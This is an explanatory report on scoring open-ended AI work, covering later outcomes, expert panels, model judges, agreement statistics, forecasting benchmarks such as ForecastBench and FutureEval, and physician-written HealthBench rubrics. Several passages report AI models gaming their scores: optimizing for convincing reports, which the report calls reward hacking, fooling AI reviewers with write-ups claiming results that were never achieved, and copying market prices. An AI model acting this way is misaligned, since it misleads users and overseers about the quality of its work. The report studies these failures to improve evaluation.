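# Scoring Open-Ended AI Work by Later Outcomes, Expert Panels and Replication

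## Why open-ended AI work is hard to score

Developers judge AI systems by scoring the work they produce. Some work is easy to score. A program can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with a stored key, or run software against a set of tests. But much of what people ask of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no answer key. Examples include medical advice, business plans and forecasts with reasons behind them. This work is open-ended, meaning that many answers would be acceptable and no automatic check separates the good ones from the bad. Scores for it still matter because people use them to decide whether a system is fit for a job, and developers use them in training to steer what the system learns.

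*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that two completely different answers can both be valid, and a single answer can meet one part of a request while falling short on another. A single pass-or-fail mark therefore leaves out much of what a user would want to know. Scoring is also hard because the fact that would settle whether the work was right may not exist yet.

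Suppose an investor asks a language model whether a new heart drug will pass its trial, in which doctors randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo. The drug passes if patients taking it do better on an outcome the organisers named in advance, by a margin too large to explain easily by chance. The model writes a ten-page report that puts the probability of success at 65%, two years before the trial's results are due.

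### What a reader can check at once

On the day the report arrives, the investor can check its length and format, and a short program can confirm that the cited articles exist. A careful reader can find out in a few more hours whether those articles support the claims and whether the description of the trial matches its public registration. Failing these checks shows that a report is bad, but a report that passes them all may still be wrong about the drug, which is what the investor wanted to understand.

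Asking a trial's lead investigator to predict its outcome would not help much either. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials how likely their own trial was to succeed on its main outcome, and 740 replied. By June 2019, nearly six years after the survey began, results were in for 104 of the trials. The average forecast for these trials had been 59.6%, but only 43.3% succeeded. On the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, the investigators did no better than someone who said 50% every time. Their forecasts were still somewhat informative, since successful trials tended to have higher forecasts than the others. Five in six of the invited investigators did not reply, so the figures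 may not hold for lead investigators in general.

Precise numbers in the model's report would also give little reason to trust it. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested language models on 7,207 registered trials and found that they had only modest skill at predicting results from a trial's plan. Their ranges, meant to contain the true result 90% of the time, did so 58 to 70% of the time.

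### Ground truth and proxies

Ground truth is the verdict that evaluators treat as correct and compare other scores against. For the drug report it is the trial's result, and even this takes work to establish. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, set up a public contest in predicting trial results and had to make sure that no results had leaked before the entries came in. Official registries can lag by years, and results can appear first in an obscure article. Checking 50 trials by hand took two to four hours per trial and produced one doubtful case, a blurry LinkedIn photograph of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results.

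A proxy is a measure that people use in place of the one they want because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. The share of citations that check out and the investor's impression on reading the drug report are both proxies for the report's quality. Whether a measure is a proxy depends on the question. A cardiologist's opinion of the report is a proxy when the question is whether the drug works, but researchers testing a cheaper grader often treat that opinion as ground truth because they have nothing better.

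### Why training favours quick scores

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This takes a very large number of scores, so a verdict that takes two years to arrive, or an afternoon of a cardiologist's time, is impractical. Developers can train on old trials with known results, and Wang and colleagues provide 7,292 of them. But the text the model learned from may have included those results, in which case the model can score well by recalling them.

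*What Broke & Why* (2026), an engineering handbook on this stage of training, advises developers to score answers with a program where they can, because flattery can't affect the result. Where no program can check the answer, developers train a second model on human preferences to supply the score, and the model in training may learn to exploit errors in that approximation. The handbook therefore recommends making a task checkable if at all possible, and most of its own tasks were chosen partly because a program could check them. This is sound engineering, but it draws effort towards tasks with checkable answers, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) puts the vast majority of real-world tasks outside that category.

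Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from a group that studies AI progress, notes that people struggle to say what makes a piece of writing good, which makes it hard for companies to measure improvement and train models towards it. Its author gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of survey results and asked for an article. The draft looked passable, but it had factual errors and explanations that lacked substance. After two rounds of feedback totalling about forty comments, the author preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

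### The measurable and the wanted

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), made a much broader argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning widens the gap between what people can do for goals that are easy to measure and what they can do for other goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, and machine learning extends this trial and error to an enormous number of strategies. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no such signal to learn from, and must understand what would make for a good decision and why. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, among other examples.

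People will respond by choosing proxies for what they care about. These will work for a while, but under enough optimization pressure they will stop tracking what people care about. A police force with a target for fewer complaints can make the streets safer, or it can suppress the complaints. People can fix a proxy when they notice the problem, but Christiano expects this work to become too complex for unaided human reasoning and to be taken over by systems that again pursue something easy to measure. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

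In the drug report example, a model scored on investors' impressions learns to do whatever improves those impressions. This includes sound reasoning, but also a confident tone about a result that nobody can check for two years.

Christiano was describing what happens if alignment fails, and said in the comments under the post that he expected people would most likely solve the problem. The evidence that today's systems show an early form of the problem is only suggestive. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, reports that AI models seemed to be getting better at making work look good faster than at making it good, especially on tasks that are hard to check. The essay attributes this mostly to how developers grade such tasks in training. The report is based mostly on one heavy user's experience with two Anthropic models on unusually hard tasks,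 so it is hard to tell whether the gap was widening or the user's expectations were rising. The author thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would shrink greatly within a year, but that something similar would very likely persist on work where experts disagree.

Christiano's account is open to two reasonable objections. Training needs so many scores that a company can spend little on each one, but it checks the finished system far less often and can spend thousands of times more on each check. These more careful checks might catch problems that the training scores had encouraged. A model that learns to follow instructions on short tasks may also keep following them on long ones, which experiments can test.

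The experiment needs a score other than the quick proxy. Suppose a developer trains a model on investors' impressions of its reports and then uses investors' impressions to test it as well. The score will rise whether the reports have become more accurate or only more convincing. The second case is a form of reward hacking. To distinguish the two, the developer has to compare the reports' forecasts with trial results, or with another verdict that was not used in training.

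### Where slower verdicts come from

The simplest way to score open-ended work is delayed resolution, which means waiting until a later event shows whether the work was right. In a contest designed by Wang and colleagues, entrants submit predictions before a three-month window opens, and only clinical trials whose results first become public during that window count. In a pilot on 240 past trials, the best of the 2025 models scored about 74% on whether a treatment would beat its comparator, where guessing scores 50%. An investor can learn little from a single outcome, though, because a 65% forecast allows for failure about one time in three. It takes many reports and many trials to show whether the model's forecasts deserve trust. Even then, the outcomes don't show whether the reasoning was sound, since a bad argument can reach the right answer.

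An expert panel can grade a report within days. Two or more qualified people, such as a cardiologist and a trial statistician, grade it separately or after discussion, often using a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. They can also grade the reasoning, for instance by checking whether the report overlooks the failure of a similar drug. Grading is easier in professions that already have settled ways of judging work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for human contestants. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends doing the same in science, law and journalism. The lead investigators' record is a reason to expect less of panels when they judge whether the heart drug will work.

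Some open-ended work includes a claimed finding that others can try to obtain again. Suppose the drug report relies on the model's own analysis of earlier trials, which seems to show that this family of drugs works better in patients over 65. A statistician could rerun the analysis on the same data, which is called reproduction. Replication tests the claim with new data or a new experiment, here with new patients, and can reveal that the pattern was due to chance. Replication may cost as much as the original research, and it can't test the report's advice.

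Because all of this is slow or expensive, developers also use a model judge, a language model that grades another system's work. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge marks each criterion of a rubric and the marks are combined into one score that can be used for training. A judge could mark the drug report in seconds. But it has no more access to the trial's result than the cardiologist does, so its score is a proxy, usually for a panel's verdict, and depends heavily on the quality of the judge. The Redwood Research essay describes write-ups that convinced AI reviewers the work had achieved things it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact type of cheating.

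### Measuring agreement between graders

Whether a model judge can stand in for a panel depends on how often the two agree, and on how often the panel's members agree with one another. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. In this invented example, two graders mark the same 100 drug reports:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
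|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Grader A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Each grader passes 80% of the reports, and they agree on 80%. That sounds respectable. But two graders who each passed 80% at random, without reading a word, would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the reports and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and so would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

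κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows that grader B passed half of the 20 reports that grader A failed. An investor who wants a grader to catch bad reports would care more about these reports than about the 70 easy passes.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of verdicts. If each grader had passed 50 reports and failed 50, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A judge that passed every report unread would agree with grader A 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa measures correctness, since two graders who share a mistaken belief about heart drugs will agree and both be wrong.

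### Why the question has become pressing

For years developers could put much of this off, because benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) whose answers could be checked automatically still separated better models from worse ones. Many no longer do. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and near the highest level that seems possible. The paper's index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected from a test of that size. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation, and benchmarks with private test questions were no less saturated than public ones. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* said that most benchmarks stay useful for months and very good ones for a year or two.

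The EvalEval Coalition's saturation study (2026) found that open-ended formats did no better than multiple choice at keeping models distinguishable. Epoch AI still considers hard-to-grade work one of the most promising areas for new benchmarks, now that short text problems that are easy to grade and that human experts solve better than models are no longer informative. However, benchmarks for hard-to-grade work take more time and money to build.

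## Forecasts scored when the event is known

Forecasts are the simplest open-ended work to score by later outcomes, because each one is a probability that an event will happen, and the event then happens or doesn't. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models this way against some of the best human forecasters. The models were well behind at first but are now roughly level. How reliable this result is depends partly on the scoring rule, but more on which questions have resolved so far and what the models could look up before answering.

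### The Brier score

Most of these tests use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster stated and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and right scores 0.

Suppose the heart drug's trial has a true 65% chance of success. The last column of the table shows the score a forecaster can expect for each probability they might state. This is the average of the scores for success and failure, weighted by 65% and 35%.

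| Stated probability | Score if the trial succeeds | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.2275 |
| 80% | 0.0400 | 0.6400 | 0.2500 |
| 90% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.2900 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.3500 |

Stating 65% gives the best expected score. Hedging to 50% or exaggerating to 80% costs 0.0225, and claiming certainty costs much more. The same holds for any true probability p, because the expected score works out as

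p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the event is. The remaining term, (f − p)², is a penalty that is zero only when f equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Many natural rules lack it. If evaluators used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, then when p is 65%, the average penalty would be 0.455 for stating 65% but only 0.35 for stating 100%, so forecasters would score better by overstating their confidence.

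Raw scores under this formula are hard to compare because they also depend on how predictable the events are. A forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would average 0.2275 on events with a 65% chance and 0.0475 on events with a 95% chance, so whoever got the easier questions would look more skilled. Designers have to give every forecaster the same questions or correct for difficulty.

### From a report to a question

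A resolvable question names an event, a deadline and the source that will settle it. The claim that a drug "looks promising" has none of these, so nobody can score it. For the heart drug, the question might be whether the trial's organisers will report, by the end of 2028, that patients taking the drug did better than those on placebo on the outcome named in the trial's registration, with a p-value below 0.05. A ten-page report can yield several such questions, for instance whether the drug will cut heart attacks by more than a fifth, or whether a regulator will approve it within a year of the results. Probabilities for all of them reveal more about the report's reasoning than a single probability would. The report's advice on whether to invest still can't be scored this way.

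The wording of a forecasting question has to cover awkward cases, such as organisers stopping a trial early or changing its main outcome. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives the AI systems in its tournaments resolution criteria and fine print for each question, but it still had to leave out questions with resolution problems when it compared the systems with people. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of a question about whether a human will step foot on Mars "by 2030". Unless the fine print defines the deadline, a landing in June 2030 could be scored as a yes or a no. A forecaster who understands the event well can therefore score badly by reading the question differently from the person who resolves it.

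Language models can also write forecasting questions, but they may write bad ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports trial runs in which AI systems wrote questions that presupposed nonexistent data and left the resolution criteria ambiguous. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in finding faults in AI forecasting, but anyone can check this complaint by reading the questions.

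Unpublished experiments are good material for forecasting questions. Researchers often name their main measure before they start, which supplies most of the question's wording. If the result is already in a laboratory's files, the researchers can collect forecasts and score them the same day. The contest that Wang and colleagues built around clinical trials is similar, except that its organisers wait for the results to become public.

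Forecast scores can be misleading if a result leaked before the forecast was made, which Wang and colleagues had to guard against. They can also be misleading if researchers publish successes more readily than failures, because experiments will then seem to succeed more often among resolved questions than they do overall. This may affect Benjamin and colleagues' survey of lead investigators, because most of its trials had no results yet.

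### ForecastBench

The best-known public test of this kind is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. It compares language models with superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks the benchmark issues 500 new questions, split evenly between two types.

Software generates the dataset questions from templates and public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. One question was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days over the previous year. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Market questions, such as whether the US would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026, come from prediction markets and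 forecasting platforms. The two types count equally in the overall score.

ForecastBench has two leaderboards. On the Baseline leaderboard, models answer without tools or market prices, which isolates the model's own ability. The Tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web search and combining several models, and ForecastBench supplies the current price for market questions. Most published comparisons with superforecasters use the Tournament leaderboard.

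The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered up to 200 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, counts 39 superforecasters. The best models of the time did about as well as the median member of the public but clearly worse than the superforecasters.

Newer models have answered entirely different questions from the superforecasters, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If a forecaster gives 30% to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.09. If the market price was 20%, its squared error is 0.04, and the adjusted score is 0.05. A negative figure would mean the forecaster beat the market. ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty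 so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. This works only because some older models answered questions from both periods, which allows the superforecasters to be compared with the newest models.

In March 2026 FRI began to publish these results as a Brier Index, which puts them on a scale where higher is better:

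Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The conversion doesn't change the order of the entrants.

### FutureEval

Metaculus avoids the difficulty adjustment by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. Its FutureEval tournaments compare AI forecasting programs, called bots, with ten of the platform's best human forecasters, called Pros. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of these. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Some questions had numerical answers, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and others were multiple choice.

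Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten Pros into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots by their results on the questions that the Pros didn't answer. Otherwise it would have picked some bots for their luck on the 99 shared questions and counted that luck as skill.

The head-to-head score is also strictly proper, but it uses logarithms instead of squares. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. If the bots gave that outcome 70% and the Pros gave it 80%, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13.4. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. These points can't be converted directly into Brier points.

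### Results from October 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Bastani and colleagues calculated that superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance from 0.25 to 0, and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. Several models had overtaken the median member of the public, who dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. If progress continued in a straight line, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

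FRI then opened the benchmark to outside teams. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap was 0.017 by early 2026. Two systems shared second place. One, from the AI company xAI, averages eight forecasts from a preview of its Grok 4.20 model, which has a search tool. The other, from the forecasting company Cassi, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news on them, and combines forecasts from several models.

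In July, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, Cassi's newest, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to one side about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also indistinguishable from superforecasters (p ≈ 0.15 for each). Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which FRI considers in some ways the better test because they often require judgement about one-off events.

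A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference, but there may still be one. FRI said that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

FutureEval shows a more sudden change. In the table, a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
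| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

In mid-2025 Metaculus could see no clear trend in the scores, and in the next comparison the bots almost closed the gap with the Pros. In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an even smaller gap for the summer, though the bots' improvement since spring was not statistically significant.

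The best people kept a clearer lead as individuals. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. A larger team didn't help the bots. In summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far below the team of ten bots. The median cancels out errors in different directions, but it can't make up for many weak forecasters.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In September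 an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The next winner will not be known before the fall Cup closes on 1 January 2027.

Finishing first is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, and the more bots enter, the more likely it is that one of them gets lucky. Rewarding high places can also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. The Brier and logarithmic scores reward honesty when a forecaster wants a good average, but a forecaster who only cares about winning may do better with bold forecasts that usually fail. The summer FutureEval season is a fairer comparison, and it ended nearly level.

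### How many questions it takes

Luck on individual questions can easily hide a gap of 0.02 Brier points. Suppose that two forecasters answer the same questions, and that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from one question to the next. This figure is an assumption, and forecasters who answer much alike will have a smaller one. Over n independent questions, the average difference then has a standard error of 0.15/√n. Researchers commonly treat a gap as real when it is at least two standard errors from zero, so a gap of 0.02 needs a standard error of 0.01:

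n = (0.15 / 0.01)² = 225

Detecting a gap of 0.01 requires a standard error of 0.005 and therefore 900 questions. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. With 225 questions, the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02 is only about 50%, because random variation will put the measured gap below 0.02 about as often as above it. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 440 questions.

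The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one war may all depend on the same ceasefire, and ForecastBench's forecast periods for a single data series overlap. If questions come in groups of five and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so 225 becomes 675 and 900 becomes 2,700. Adding another question about the same ceasefire helps far less than adding one about something else.

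The real tests are small by this standard. The interval for the spring FutureEval season implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. With that much variation, establishing a lead of 1.25 points would take around 850 independent questions, and establishing a lead of 0.26 points would take almost 20,000. The Pros answered 99 questions. According to Dominus, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered on ForecastBench have resolved. These tests can show that a large gap has closed, but they have little power to show who is ahead now.

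### Short horizons and an old human baseline

ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but it can score a forecast only after the event's date. Its first forecasts date from July 2024, and the next horizon after one year is three years, so the earliest three-year forecasts on dataset questions come due in July 2027. Good Judgment pointed out in April 2026 that the resolved questions were weighted towards the shortest horizons and dataset questions. These suit language models, which can process a lot of data and calculate how often similar events have happened. The scores can't show whether skill at predicting next month's inflation carries over to predicting the result of a drug trial that reports in two years. By the time a long-range question resolves, the developer has usually replaced the model that answered it.

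The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July report, objected that FRI compared systems that keep improving with people who had answered once, two years earlier. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on forecasting shows that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment has an obvious stake in this argument, but the facts about the design are not in dispute. FRI had already said in July that its comparison relied on an extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. FutureEval already had new human forecasts each season, and its near tie makes the July result easier to believe.

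Comparing Brier Index figures from different dates can be misleading. In April 2026 superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, though their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back, which rises when market forecasts are less accurate on newly resolved questions. The gap between two entrants on the same day is more informative than either score alone.

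These tests include hardly any conditional questions, such as an investor's question about how likely the drug is to succeed if the organisers enrol older patients. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when FRI tried conditional questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, put only a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one. A 5% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.9025. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander describes repeated underestimates.

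### Copying the market price

In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues, who run ForecastBench, noticed that GPT-4.5 led on market questions although several newer models had entered. The prompts had included the market price, and GPT-4.5 was repeating it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Prediction markets are fairly accurate, so a model that copies their prices can score well without doing any forecasting.

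Dominus worked out how good that score would be. The figures below are Brier Index scores on market questions in August 2026. The first two are medians for models that FRI ran itself with basic prompts.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| FRI's model runs, no price in the prompt | 51.5 |
| FRI's model runs, price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
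| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

FRI's models were barely more accurate than a constant forecast of 50% when they were not given the market price. They did much better when given the price, but still worse than if they had simply copied it. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they were given.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the exceptions. Copying the market price can't fully explain Cassi's result, because even the newer price from the day forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters also saw the market price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning. Tested individually, both beat the price by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). But 527 tests will produce a few results like these by luck, and after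 correcting for that, no entry demonstrably beats the market. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures still deserve attention because other people had singled out these two before the analysis. That is fair, though they had singled out Cassi because it was already at the top of the leaderboard.

Good Judgment complained that the July report didn't mention copying. It also described a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to the system's explanations, it had relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' predictions, says they have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

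FRI says copying is a known feature of the Tournament leaderboard. It had reported the problem itself and pointed readers to the Baseline leaderboard, where models see no prices. When Dominus asked about the scoring, FRI replied that Tournament systems have tools and can find prices for themselves, so the market is the right standard for them. The difficulty adjustment applies that standard, since a system can rank above the market only by outperforming it. This is a reasonable defence of the rankings, but an investor can't learn from them how well a system would do without a market to consult. FRI told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

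Cassi's method shows how hard it is to separate a system's own forecasting ability from its ability to use market prices. An earlier version compared its finished forecast with the market price, and a language model could revise the forecast if the two were far apart. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. A human forecaster might sensibly do the same, but few people bet on whether an obscure heart drug will pass its trial, so the system would have to forecast such questions without this step. FutureEval comes closer to testing a system's own ability because Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, although a bot can still look for prices elsewhere.

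### Ways round the wait

Developers who want scores sooner usually run backtests. They ask the model about events that happened after its training data ended, and they limit its searches to pages published before those events. They get scores within hours and can repeat the test after every change to the system.

A backtest can't guarantee that the model had no access to the answer. Karger and colleagues point out that a model's knowledge cutoff is often an estimate, and that later stages of training may add newer facts. Searches can also reveal the answer, for instance when a website updates an old article without changing its date. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned about the outcome is a weak remedy, since nobody can check whether the instruction worked.

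Small leaks matter because the gaps between scores are small. In a backtest on two past ForecastBench rounds, the AIA Forecaster system scored 0.108, just ahead of the superforecasters' 0.111 (lower is better). Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. If its score without leaks were 0.111, seeing the outcome on fewer than 3% of the questions would be enough to lower it to 0.108. The leaks may not have had this effect, but the lead is too small to rule it out.

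Newer models may have an advantage even without leaks. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, checked a sample of searches from a backtest of Claude Opus 5 and found no terms that only made sense in hindsight. But the model's training data ended closer to the events, and FutureSearch couldn't rule out that it searched more precisely because that data included more of the recent news. This may account for part of an apparent improvement in forecasting. If developers try fifty versions of a system on the same past questions and keep the best one, its score will also be partly due to luck.

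Researchers can also test forecasters on games instead of past events. Alexander describes work at FRI with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from there as often as they like, to see how often each outcome follows and what the change caused. They don't have to wait long for results, and news of the outcome can't leak to the forecasters. However, they have to assume that the difference between ordinary and causal forecasting is similar in the game and in the real world. When a real outcome would take too long to observe, researchers can score forecasts of an early sign of it, such as a change in blood pressure when the outcome is heart attacks.

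Consistency checks need only forecasts on several related questions, not outcomes. Suppose a model gives the heart drug a 65% chance of passing its trial, a 50% chance of approval by 2030, and a 10% chance of both. These can't all be right, because they imply a 65% + 50% − 10% = 105% chance that at least one of the two happens. A trader could exploit the mistake with contracts that pay $1 if their event happens, priced at the model's forecasts. The trader would sell the two single contracts for $1.15 and buy the contract on both for $0.10, leaving $1.05. Whatever happens to the drug, the trader would owe at most $1 overall.

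ForecastBench's original design included questions that can be used to check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. Half of the 1,000 questions in a round combined two other questions, and models gave a probability for each of the four possible combinations of outcomes. Those four probabilities have to add up to 100% and fit the model's answers to the two questions when asked separately.

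A consistency check takes seconds, and a failure proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but a pass proves very little. A model could pass by giving every single event a 50% probability and every combination of two events 25%, without using any information about heart drugs. If developers trained a model on consistency alone, it could learn to forecast this way.

Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts. The organisers divide forecasters into two groups and score each person by how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to be careful and honest, the most obvious way to match them is to work out the right answer. Scores are available as soon as everyone has answered, even for questions that never resolve, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted.

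Scoring forecasters by how close they come to another group's forecast penalizes them for using information the others don't have. Suppose a forecaster has noticed a flaw in an earlier trial of the heart drug and puts its chance of success at 30%, but expects the other group to say 60%. The forecaster would get the best score by saying 60%. ForecastBench's original design used a similar rule for market questions that hadn't resolved, scoring each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. This was less of a problem because the outcome replaced the crowd forecast once it was known, and crowd forecasts tend to become more accurate as the resolution date approaches.

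In an experiment, Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to those of the platform's users. The new prompt matched users' forecasts better than the old one, but it did worse when scored by actual outcomes. On live questions in fall 2025, it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the old prompt.

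## Expert-written rubrics and blind expert comparison

Forecast scores cover only claims that a later event can settle. A doctor's reply to a worried parent and the investment advice in the heart drug report make few such claims. To score this kind of work, evaluators turn to experts, usually in one of two ways. Experts can list in advance what a good answer should contain, and each answer is then scored against the list. Or they can read two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The two methods can rank the same work differently.

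### Marking against a rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, uses expert-written rubrics. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians who practise in 60 countries. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all.

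For each conversation, a physician lists what a good reply would do and which mistakes it might make. Each item becomes a criterion with points, positive for something the reply should do and negative for a mistake. The model under test writes its reply, and a second model, GPT-4.1, marks every criterion as met or not met. The physicians' work ends once the rubric exists, so OpenAI can score next year's model without asking them again. The score is

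score = points from all the criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a user has chest pain spreading into the left arm. In an invented rubric for this case, a reply earns 10 points for telling the user to get emergency care at once and 5 for explaining why the symptoms are worrying. It loses 8 for suggesting that the user drive to hospital alone. A reply can earn at most 15 points.

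| What the reply does | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care and explains the symptoms | 10 + 5 = 15 | 15/15 = 100% |
| Only explains the symptoms | 5 | 5/15 = 33% |
| Urges emergency care but suggests driving there alone | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2/15 = 13% |
| Only suggests driving to hospital alone | −8 | −8/15 = −53% |

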